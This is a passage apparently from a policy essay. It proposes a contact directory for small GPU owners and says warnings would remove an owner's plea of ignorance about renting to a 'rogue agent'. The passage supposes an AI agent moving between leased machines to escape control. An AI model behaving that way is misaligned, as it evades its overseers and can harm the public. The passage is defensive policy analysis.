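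Collecting contact details might be the least burdensome improvement. The proposal would require each provider to give Commerce the name, email and phone number of a person responsible for its checks. A government could ask small GPU owners for similar details without making them verify customers. Someone who traced an attack to a lease on Akash could then call the owner instead of trying to identify them from a blockchain address. The same directory could be used to warn other owners while the agent was looking for a new machine.

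A warning would also change the owner's legal position. Under the proposal, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". An owner who kept renting to a rogue agent after a specific warning could no longer honestly plead ignorance.
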